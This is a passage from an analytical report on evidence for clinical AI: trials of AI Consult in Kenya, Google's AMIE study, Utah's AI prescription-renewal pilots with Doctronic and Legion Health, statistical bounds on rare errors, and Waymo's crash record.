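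Two patients whose cases AI Consult had flagged died during the study. One was an infant with a fever and low oxygen, whose officer had access to the tool. It issued several red warnings and recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them. The other was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer did not have access. The tool was running silently and had recommended a closer examination of the heart and lungs. Korom and colleagues judge that both deaths might have been preventable if the officers had seen and followed the advice. A system with more authority could have ordered the oxygen itself, but someone would still have had to give it.

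### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a stricter test. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. It excluded planned wellness visits and anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral, so it provides little evidence about the most urgent cases.

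The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which officers had used the tool, then decided which events counted as treatment failures.

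| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Death or hospitalisation | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Correct decision about antibiotics for patients with fever | 42% | 46% |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure in adults | 4.7% | 5.5% |
| Diagnosis of malnutrition in young children who were assessed | 38% | 36% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not show whether there is a small benefit or none.

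As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Across 2,000 records, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The University of Birmingham's title, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, reflects these results rather than the main outcome. The tool cost about 4 US cents per patient and spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower, so it paid for itself if only those two amounts are counted.

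Several things may explain why patients did not clearly benefit. About 98% avoided treatment failure even without the tool, which left little room for improvement. Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, so their care may have been better than average. Officers also followed much of the advice only partly.

That last point could support giving the AI more autonomy. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings from the trial and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered only 284 of these responses justified. If the officers were often wrong to depart from the advice, patients might have done better had it taken effect automatically.

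But the experts judged 42 of the 1,000 recommendations at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and these would have taken effect too. They reviewed only red warnings, so their review does not show how often the tool stayed green when a patient was in danger.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu and colleagues recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. The researchers had chosen the number of patients to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in deaths and hospitalisations, and they decided not to extend the trial.

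A study in Nigeria by Abaluck and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between the quality of notes and the quality of care. Raman and colleagues report that the study involved health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers made the final decisions, but a language model's advice led them to rethink which tests to order and what diagnosis to make. Notes written with the model's help received better ratings, but the workers became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them.

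Advice that health workers act on, and that produces better notes, may still not improve care. Whether it does is the kind of question about outcomes that Raman and colleagues say no benchmark can settle. In Nigeria such advice didn't improve testing, and in Kenya any benefit to patients was too small for a trial of more than 9,000 people to detect. A regulator should therefore give little weight to a developer's claim that clinicians like a system or that reviewers prefer its notes.

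### AMIE and 100 urgent care patients

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) takes the patient's history itself, which is closer to what an unsupervised system would have to do than AI Consult's task of commenting on a history that an officer has already taken. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of AMIE between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital where o1 had diagnosed emergency patients from their records. Many of the researchers worked for Google.

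One hundred patients chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their symptoms, summarised their answers so that they could correct any mistakes, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live through a shared screen and could stop it. The patient's own clinician received the transcript and made all decisions about care.

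The supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation, but they added something three times. The first remark was a question about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, and the second explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that the date of a past operation was in the future. None of these patients was in immediate danger, but the first two remarks were the kind of safety check that a system working alone would have to make itself.

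Eight weeks after the appointment, doctors read each patient's record to establish the final diagnosis. For 90% of the 98 patients who had also seen their clinician, AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses had included the final one or something very close. It was among the top three for 75% and first for 56%. The 90% is the most relevant figure if AMIE is helping a doctor prepare, but the 56% would matter more if it had to choose a treatment alone. Even then, an incorrect diagnosis would not always lead to the wrong treatment.

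These results are far better than those of the people who used chatbots in the Oxford trial, which fits the finding from *SymptomAI* that a model does better when it leads the interview. But this study and the Oxford trial differ in too many ways for a direct comparison. The 90% figure may also be somewhat too high, because no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. Those diagnoses rested largely on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's suggestions first. Clinicians who had read the transcript reported in 57% of survey responses that it had definitely or probably changed what they did.

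AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which neither the patient nor the clinician saw. Doctors who did not know who had written each plan found AMIE's about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians', but less practical and less cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of seeing the patient, so this is a good result for AMIE. However, nobody carried out AMIE's plans, so the doctors could judge them only on paper.

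The study was also selective about its patients. Clinic staff had already decided that none of them needed emergency care. Each had to have one main complaint, speak English as their primary language and use a computer rather than a phone. Brodeur and colleagues excluded known pregnancy and mental health complaints, but two patients turned out to have such a concern during the conversation, because the reason in their record was not what they wanted to discuss. A service that accepts only certain conditions therefore can't rely on the booking form to keep other patients out. It has to recognise them during the conversation and pass them to a person.

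### Confidence thresholds

A system can use a confidence threshold to select which patients to pass on. It estimates how likely its diagnosis is to be right and handles the case only if the estimate is above a set level. Saenz and colleagues (2026) used this method in the American telemedicine study of autonomous primary care that produced the 96.3% agreement rate. Sivanathan and colleagues object that the threshold excluded the system's weaker answers from that rate, including 82.1% of the diagnoses later judged unrelated to the true one.

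The objection is fair if someone quotes 96.3% as the system's accuracy with all patients. Since agreement was only 87.0% below the threshold, the overall rate depends on how many patients fall there. If *x* is the share below the threshold, agreement across all patients is

(1 − *x*) × 96.3% + *x* × 87.0%.

If *x* is 30% (an invented figure), the overall rate is 93.5%.

But the same filter can make a service safer if a doctor sees every patient below the threshold. Out of 1,000 patients, the system in this example would handle 700 and disagree with the clinician on 26 of them. If it handled all 1,000, it would disagree on 65. Sending 300 patients to a doctor therefore avoids 39 disagreements, but the doctor also sees 261 patients for whom the system would have reached the same diagnosis. In such a service, 96.3% is the right figure for the patients the AI handles alone, as long as the developer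 also reports how many patients are sent to a doctor.

A threshold protects patients only if the system's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong. The threshold might not have helped the woman who lifted a suitcase. In the headache simulation, GPT-5.2 kept giving firm answers when most of the history was missing, and a system that behaves this way could clear the threshold with the wrong diagnosis. Regulators should therefore test the threshold on both complete and incomplete histories. They should also check that patients whose cases fall below it reach a doctor, which may be difficult in places that adopted AI because they had no doctors.

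Sivanathan and colleagues report that, besides applying the threshold, the study included only encounters that focused on a single problem and ended with a fairly definite diagnosis. The 87.0% therefore applies to fairly straightforward cases. A live service can't select patients this way, because nobody knows at the start of a consultation whether it will end in a definite diagnosis.

The agreement figures also don't show whether patients recovered or whether the disagreements involved a cold or a heart attack.

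### Nineteen trials among 4,609 studies

Few studies of medical language models come even this close to real practice. One review that Sivanathan and colleagues cite covered 519 evaluations published up to early 2024 and found that only 5% used data from real patient care. A larger review, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, covered 4,609 studies up to late 2025. It included the 19 prospective randomised trials with real-world data mentioned earlier, which make up about 1 in 243 of the studies.

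More trials will follow, and one good trial can be more informative than hundreds of benchmark results. The Kenyan trial, which appeared too late for that review, is among the most informative so far because it followed thousands of patients and measured their outcomes, though a clinical officer still made every decision.

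## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

Utah plans to go further than the Kenyan clinics by letting AI renew prescriptions without a clinician's approval. Under a contract with the state, software from Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service, handles renewals that patients request online. Doctors approve every renewal at first. If the trial goes well, they will check only a sample, after the orders have gone to the pharmacy.

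### What the state waived

Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 the legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can arrange for the state to suspend such rules temporarily to see how an AI product performs. The Office cannot grant a waiver alone, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing, must take part. The parties signed the Doctronic contract on 23 and 24 October 2025, although the Office's document is titled *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. The state announced the programme in January 2026.

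The Division agreed that for 12 months it would not act against Doctronic for letting unlicensed software authorise renewals. It also agreed not to discipline a doctor for unprofessional conduct if she was only the named prescriber for a renewal and had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and either Doctronic or the Office can end the arrangement at any time.

The software may renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. They include treatments for high blood pressure, asthma, diabetes and depression, as well as birth control. It may not renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new drug. Its task is much narrower than primary care because a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment. The software has to decide whether anything has changed that makes the drug unsafe or useless.

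A patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescription records, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient how well the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit its guidelines, it approves the renewal. Otherwise it sends the request to a doctor. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

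### Three phases of review

The contract reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients covered | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Unsupervised decisions begin in Phase 2, because a patient may already have taken the drug by the time a doctor reads the case. By Phase 3, a mistaken renewal has at least a 90% chance of never getting a routine review. A pharmacist still handles the renewal before the patient gets the drug, and can see that it came from an AI system and refer it to a Doctronic doctor.

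Published descriptions of the phases differ. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, described a review of the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, but the contract sets the threshold at 250 patients in total. The contract's drug list has at least nine classes, so the reported version would have required at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions. With 250 patients and about 190 drugs, doctors may review many renewals of a common blood pressure pill and none of a rarer drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a Phase 2 in which the company checks only 10% of cases, although these are the first unsupervised renewals. The terms may have changed, since the Office's director can amend the plan in writing.

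The contract also sets no minimum for how often doctors must agree with Doctronic's software. The company has to report the rate, but officials decide whether it is good enough. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) promises that Phase 2 will not begin until Phase 1 has shown "consistent safety", but does not define the phrase.

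### The evidence before launch

Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth consultations, whose authors included the company's two founders. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Plans can match when diagnoses differ because many minor illnesses have the same treatment. Experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses and judged that the software had performed better in 36.1% of them, so the clinician was probably wrong in some of those cases.

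Like professional exams, the study tested a different task from the one the AI does in Utah, which is renewing prescriptions. Success at diagnosing a new sore throat is weak evidence that the AI can find out whether a patient who has taken a blood thinner for three years has developed an ulcer. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) also reports that nobody outside the company had reviewed the study. Eric Bressman, who wants AI to have a licence and a supervised period, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Phase 1 does produce such data, with a doctor checking each case, but it has used real patients from the start.

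### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, which Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both describe. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first doctor to review each recommended renewal agreed with 91% of them. In the remaining 9%, that doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Overall, 97% of the recommended renewals received approval from at least one of the two doctors. The table converts these percentages into numbers for 1,000 requests.

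| The software's decision | The doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second doctor agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | The escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalate | The escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The actual number of requests was far smaller. Fierce Healthcare refers only to a "small sample" and gives no count. Phase 1 covers 250 patients and was still running about two months after the results appeared, so the sample probably included fewer than 250 people, though some renewed several drugs.

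The 91% approval rate is more informative than the 97%, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. That second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first doctor approved, and had questioned 9% of them, another 59 would have been in dispute, and both doctors would have approved about 83% of the 720.

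Neither figure includes the escalations. If "overly cautious" means that the doctor would have renewed the drug, the software's decisions matched the doctors' on 848 of the 1,000 requests, or 85%. Because both approved most requests, they would match on about 61% by chance, so Cohen's kappa is about 0.61. That is respectable, and well above the figure for the doctors who rated notes in Penda's study with OpenAI, though the tasks were very different.

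Most of the software's apparent mistakes were too cautious. The Office called this caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and told the public it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. This might help the 87 patients who waited for a doctor unnecessarily. But the company would have to tell them apart from the 193 whose cases did need one, and the 91% agreement rate would not apply to these harder cases. The state would need a new review before each such change.

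### What agreement with the company's doctors can show

The doctors who reviewed these cases work for Doctronic. Their agreement with the software shows that, given the same information, qualified people would usually have made the same decision. It also shows that gross errors are unlikely, at least for the common drugs, and each disagreement gives the company something specific to fix. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with one another.

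The company benefits when its doctors agree with the software, because agreement moves the trial closer to its later phases. It also benefits when they call an escalation overly cautious, because that supports approving more renewals automatically. The doctors may have been conscientious, and they did question 9% of the recommended renewals. But they reviewed decisions the software had already made, so automation bias could have raised the agreement rate even without pressure from their employer.

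The doctors also judged whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the software had gathered. If a patient on a blood thinner did not mention that her stools had turned black, a sign of internal bleeding, the doctor would have read a reassuring history and agreed with the software. The 91% figure is therefore not evidence that the software collects the right facts, something the chatbots in the Oxford trial often failed to do. To test that, independent doctors would have to question some of the same patients, or read their full medical records, and decide before seeing the software's answer.

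About three months into the programme, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* listed no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk as no more than "minor-to-moderate" in cases where its doctors and software disagreed. These findings are mildly reassuring about doctors and software working together, but they do not show that the software is safe on its own, because a doctor had approved every renewal. The Office also had no robust evidence of benefit, as it had left most measurements of benefit to later phases.

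### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the programme only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling on the state to suspend it immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who keep renewing without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, told AP that when he sees patients after six months, he often finds that their medical history or situation has changed.

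The Department of Commerce, which oversees the Office and the Division, refused the next day. It replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the final version included several of their safeguards. It also criticised the board members for acting outside a public meeting. The board only advises the department, so it could not stop the programme.

The department mainly argued that the programme kept to the normal standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. This answers the objection to Phase 1 but not to the later phases, which the contract was written to reach. Other critics focused on those later phases. The American College of Physicians (ACP) objected to any renewal that a doctor didn't review at the time. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous".

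The dispute depends partly on how carefully doctors review ordinary refills, and neither the board nor the department offered figures on this. If a busy clinic approves most refills after a glance at a list, software that asks every patient about side effects could be an improvement. But if doctors often use refill requests to call patients in, as ACP suggests they should, automatic renewal would remove a check that finds disease. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group, according to Fierce Healthcare.

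### Missing medical records

The board's concern about reassessment led to a narrower question, which is whether the software should have to see a patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug. It does not reliably show that the patient's kidneys have since deteriorated, or that a hospital told her to stop taking it. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of AI Policy (2026) compared three options:

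- Doctronic could renew a drug only if it obtained the patient's record from another provider or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic would have to recommend one of these, but patients could decline both and give a reason.
- The programme would continue unchanged.

The Office chose the second option. A strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate and may have the most to gain. The Office also pointed out that other providers often renew drugs with little information. Utah pharmacists, for instance, may supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking the prescriber.

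The comparison supports a short renewal for someone about to run out of medicine, but it is less convincing for repeated 90-day renewals, as the Office conceded. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to her face to face, and missing records matter most in long-term illness.

Another part of the Office's reasoning is hard to reconcile with its recommendations. It argued that records would improve safety only modestly because the drug list already excluded medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposed that patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which all help prevent blood clots, should have current laboratory results on file before Doctronic released a refill. It also proposed a blood test for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. For these drugs, at least, safe renewal requires access to recent results, and patients should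 not be able to decline it.

The Office also wanted Doctronic to ask patients on the three clot-preventing drugs about signs of bleeding, and to send anyone who reported any to a doctor. It proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Doctors and pharmacists had publicly raised these dangers after the launch, which suggests that the earlier review had missed some of them. The state's slides list the removal of one drug and stricter rules on records among the changes to the programme.

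### Deliberate misuse, federal authority and liability

Some patients will try to deceive the software. Outside specialists tried to make it misbehave, a practice called red teaming, and reported to the state that it was potentially vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The Office concluded that ordinary users were unlikely to come to harm and that fixed blocks would stop the software from supplying controlled substances. Distinguishing ordinary users from manipulative ones is reasonable while the list of drugs includes no addictive ones. The distinction would be weaker if Doctronic extended the list, as Matt Pavelle, its other founder, hopes to do once the system has proved safe.

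Utah can suspend only its own rules. The contract leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs. The company treats its software as practising medicine, which states regulate. Some experts think the software is a medical device, which would bring it under the FDA. In January the agency said the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July a spokesperson told AP that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not tell AP whether they had sought authorisation. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, thinks the agency could keep deferring to the states or step in later. A change in federal policy could therefore disrupt a clinic that depended on automatic renewals, even if the software performed well.

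Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, raised the question of liability in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). TechTarget reports that she considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if its errors injure patients. Doctronic had told the state that it would carry malpractice insurance holding the software to the standard of a physician. But in its published terms of service, the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed, and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. For someone paying $4 a renewal, the cap would nearly always be $200.

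A court might have refused to enforce those terms, but they could have discouraged an injured patient from suing. In its May memorandum, the Office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals, and the state's slides list changes to the terms among the programme's improvements. Such terms matter more here than in an ordinary clinic, because the Division has also agreed not to discipline a doctor for a renewal issued in her name without her involvement. Once doctors stop reviewing each case, the company is the main party that can be held responsible for a mistake.

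Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after the state has accepted it and faces less scrutiny the second time. The state now lists Mello as an adviser on healthcare AI.

### Legion Health and a required agreement rate

Utah's agreement with Legion Health, an online psychiatric service, is stricter. Legion's AI may renew only non-controlled maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants, and may not renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. It must refer a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

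Legion's AI also has to reach fixed rates of agreement with doctors, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. Doctors review the first 250 requests before any prescription goes out, and the agreement rate must exceed 98%, which allows at most 4 disagreements. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the rate must exceed 99%, which allows at most 9. Doctronic's published agreement rates, 91% and 97%, would both miss the first threshold if the state counts agreement the same way for both companies.

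A fixed number is better than an undefined promise of safety, because a company cannot argue afterwards that a disappointing result was good enough. But 98% agreement may be unattainable. If Doctronic's reviewers agree with one another only about as often as they agree with the software, roughly nine times in ten, no system could agree with an independent doctor 98% of the time on similar cases. A company that reported 98% might have unusually clear-cut cases, as Legion might with its short list of drugs, or reviewers who defer to the AI.

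The other weakness is that an AI can have a high agreement rate and still miss every dangerous case, like the invented system that always answers "no haemorrhage". If 8 of 1,000 patients had developed a condition that makes renewal dangerous (again an invented figure), an AI that approved all 1,000 requests would agree with a perfect reviewer 99.2% of the time and pass. The FDA avoided this problem with IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, by discussing separate targets for missed disease and false alarms. Utah could likewise require a company's AI to catch a minimum share of dangerous renewals, and could use planted test cases to measure that share.

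### Acne treatment and the position in October 2026

In October 2026 Utah moved from renewals to first prescriptions. Nolla Health's AI will assess patients with mild to moderate acne and prescribe for them. The trial will last one year, according to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026). At first two physicians must approve each prescription, although the article's headline describes the prescribing as "without direct human oversight".

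Acne is rarely dangerous, so it is a sensible place to start, but prescribing for it is harder than renewing a prescription. Doctronic and Legion renew drugs that patients have already taken, for conditions that a clinician has already diagnosed. Nolla's AI has to recognise acne, rule out similar conditions and choose a treatment the patient may never have tried. A good record with renewals would be weak evidence that an AI can diagnose a condition and choose a new treatment.

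Utah is also adding other services. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) mentions physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists a fourth company, August AI, and reports that Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. The state's slides refer to about 40 further proposals. Officials are still considering permanent ways to regulate such products, including a licence with a "digital residency", supervision by a physician, and clinical trials.

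Doctronic has moved more slowly than its contract allowed. In July the company expected to switch to fully automated renewals soon. Around August, seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal, and the state had begun an independent review of the company's data. The original agreement was due to end around 24 October 2026, and Doctronic had until late September to request its single extension of up to a year. Bruce still listed the company among Utah's pilots on 9 October. It is unclear whether the state has granted the extension, whether doctors have stopped approving renewals in advance, and what the independent reviewers found. The published results therefore come from an AI system working under full supervision, and cannot yet show how safely it prescribes unsupervised.

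## How many observed decisions are enough

Utah's contract requires doctors to approve every renewal for Doctronic's first 250 patients before the software may act without prior approval. Suppose, hypothetically, that those doctors found no dangerous decisions in 250 cases. That record could still be luck, because a system that makes a serious error in 1 out of 1,000 cases has a 78% chance of getting through 250 cases without one. But a clean record does put a likely upper limit on the system's rate of serious errors.

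### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability of a serious error in any one case, and assume that the cases are independent, so that an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely. The probability of no errors in *n* cases is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than a 5% chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

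(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommends it to every practising surgeon, because a surgeon whose new technique has not yet harmed anyone may wrongly conclude it is safe.

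After 250 cases without a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/250, or 1.2%, so the system could still be making a serious error in about 1 in 83 cases. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, someone would have to observe 30,000 cases without a serious error. Only checked cases count towards this total. In Utah's third phase, doctors review 5–10% of renewals, so reaching 30,000 reviewed cases would take between 300,000 and 600,000 renewals.

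A single error raises the bound considerably. The probability of at most one error in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1),

and setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 4.7/*n*. The same method works for larger numbers of errors.

| Serious errors observed | Upper bound | After 250 cases | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 1.2% | 30,000 |
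| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.9% | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.5% | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 3.1% | 77,500 |

A company that had planned a trial of 30,000 cases might extend it to 47,400 after one error, and extend it again after a second. The bounds in the table would then be too optimistic, because each extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck. A regulator can prevent this by setting the number of cases and permitted errors in advance. It should also count serious errors separately, since a missed haemorrhage does far more harm than a needless scan.

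### Adding what tests have already shown

The rule of three ignores everything people knew about the system before the trial. Bayesian statistics can include it. The regulator starts with a probability that the system is safe and updates it as cases come in:

odds after the trial = odds before the trial × (chance of this record if safe ÷ chance of this record if unsafe).

In the earlier invented example, 20% of the systems submitted to a regulator are safe. Among those that pass an exam, the share rises to 22% or 71%, depending on how many unsafe systems fail it. If a safe system makes a serious error in 1 case out of 10,000 and an unsafe one in 1 out of 100, a safe system has a 97.5% chance of getting through 250 cases without an error, and an unsafe one has an 8.1% chance. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds that the system is safe by about 12. If unsafe systems err in only 1 case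 out of 1,000, a clean record multiplies the odds by only 1.25.

| Evidence before the trial | Probability safe before the trial | After 250 clean cases, if unsafe systems err in 1 in 100 | After 250 clean cases, if unsafe systems err in 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exam | 20% | 75% | 24% |
| Exam that 90% of unsafe systems pass | 22% | 77% | 26% |
| Exam that 10% of unsafe systems pass | 71% | 97% | 76% |

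Good tests can therefore be very useful, especially when dangerous errors are too rare to show up in a short trial. But an ordinary licensing exam barely changes the final probability, because nearly every leading model passes it.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback defend this use of earlier evidence in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* and warn against treating a cautious upper bound as the best estimate. A regulator who assumed that a system with no errors in 250 cases errs 1.2% of the time might reject it in favour of something worse. Using earlier evidence also carries a risk, because the developer usually supplies it and has an interest in a favourable starting probability. The regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the starting probability itself and publishing its reasons.

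### 275 million miles without a death

Driving has a longer record of unsupervised machine decisions than medicine does, and it also has a licensing test. According to testimony from RAND, an American research institute, a road test can show that an autonomous vehicle has basic driving skills but not how safe it is.

RAND researchers worked out in 2016 how much driving would be enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American death rate in 2013, which was 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If *F* is the rate of failure per mile, the vehicle's reliability *R* is 1 − *F*. The confidence *C* that a developer can claim after *n* miles without a failure is

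*C* = 1 − *R*^*n*, which gives *n* = ln(1 − *C*)/ln(*R*).

With *C* at 95%, the cars must drive 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

If nobody died, that much driving would show only that the cars are no worse than people. If their true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, a developer would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. Less serious outcomes are easier to study because they happen more often. Reported injuries occurred 77 times per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do. If their true injury rate were 20% lower,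 a developer would need 161 million miles for the same 80% chance of demonstrating it.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove cars safe by test-driving them before sale. They recommended simulations and other tests, followed by pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since come close to the 275 million miles, with paying passengers rather than test drivers. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road in the same places. The crash counts below are estimates based on the reductions it published.

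| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crashes with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crashes that injured a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They also show how much a safety claim depends on which outcome is measured. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim to be "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the figures for serious injuries, but for all injuries the ratio is between five and six. The reduction was smallest, 48%, for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

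Waymo's researchers had published earlier peer-reviewed comparisons. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises the one at 7.1 million miles, which found 80% fewer crashes with injuries and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of liability claims over 25.3 million miles, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. Compared with only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so better brakes and sensors in modern cars explain little of the gap.

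The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and minor scrapes that a person would not report to the police, which left 64 crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers', and its injury crash rate was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

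The institute analysed the data independently but did not collect it. Companies must report their crashes to the federal government but not their mileage, which Waymo discloses voluntarily. Other robotaxi companies don't disclose theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Auto Service World reports that nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in these crashes were empty, which left fewer people to be hurt. This probably explains only part of the benefit, since the injury figures include people outside the car and, in Waymo's data, crashes in which an airbag opened also fell by 82%.

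Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison of deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes as a separate category. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just approach the standard set by Kalra and Paddock. The published comparison also excludes motorways and includes no snowy cities. It uses all drivers as its benchmark, including drunk and distracted ones, because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

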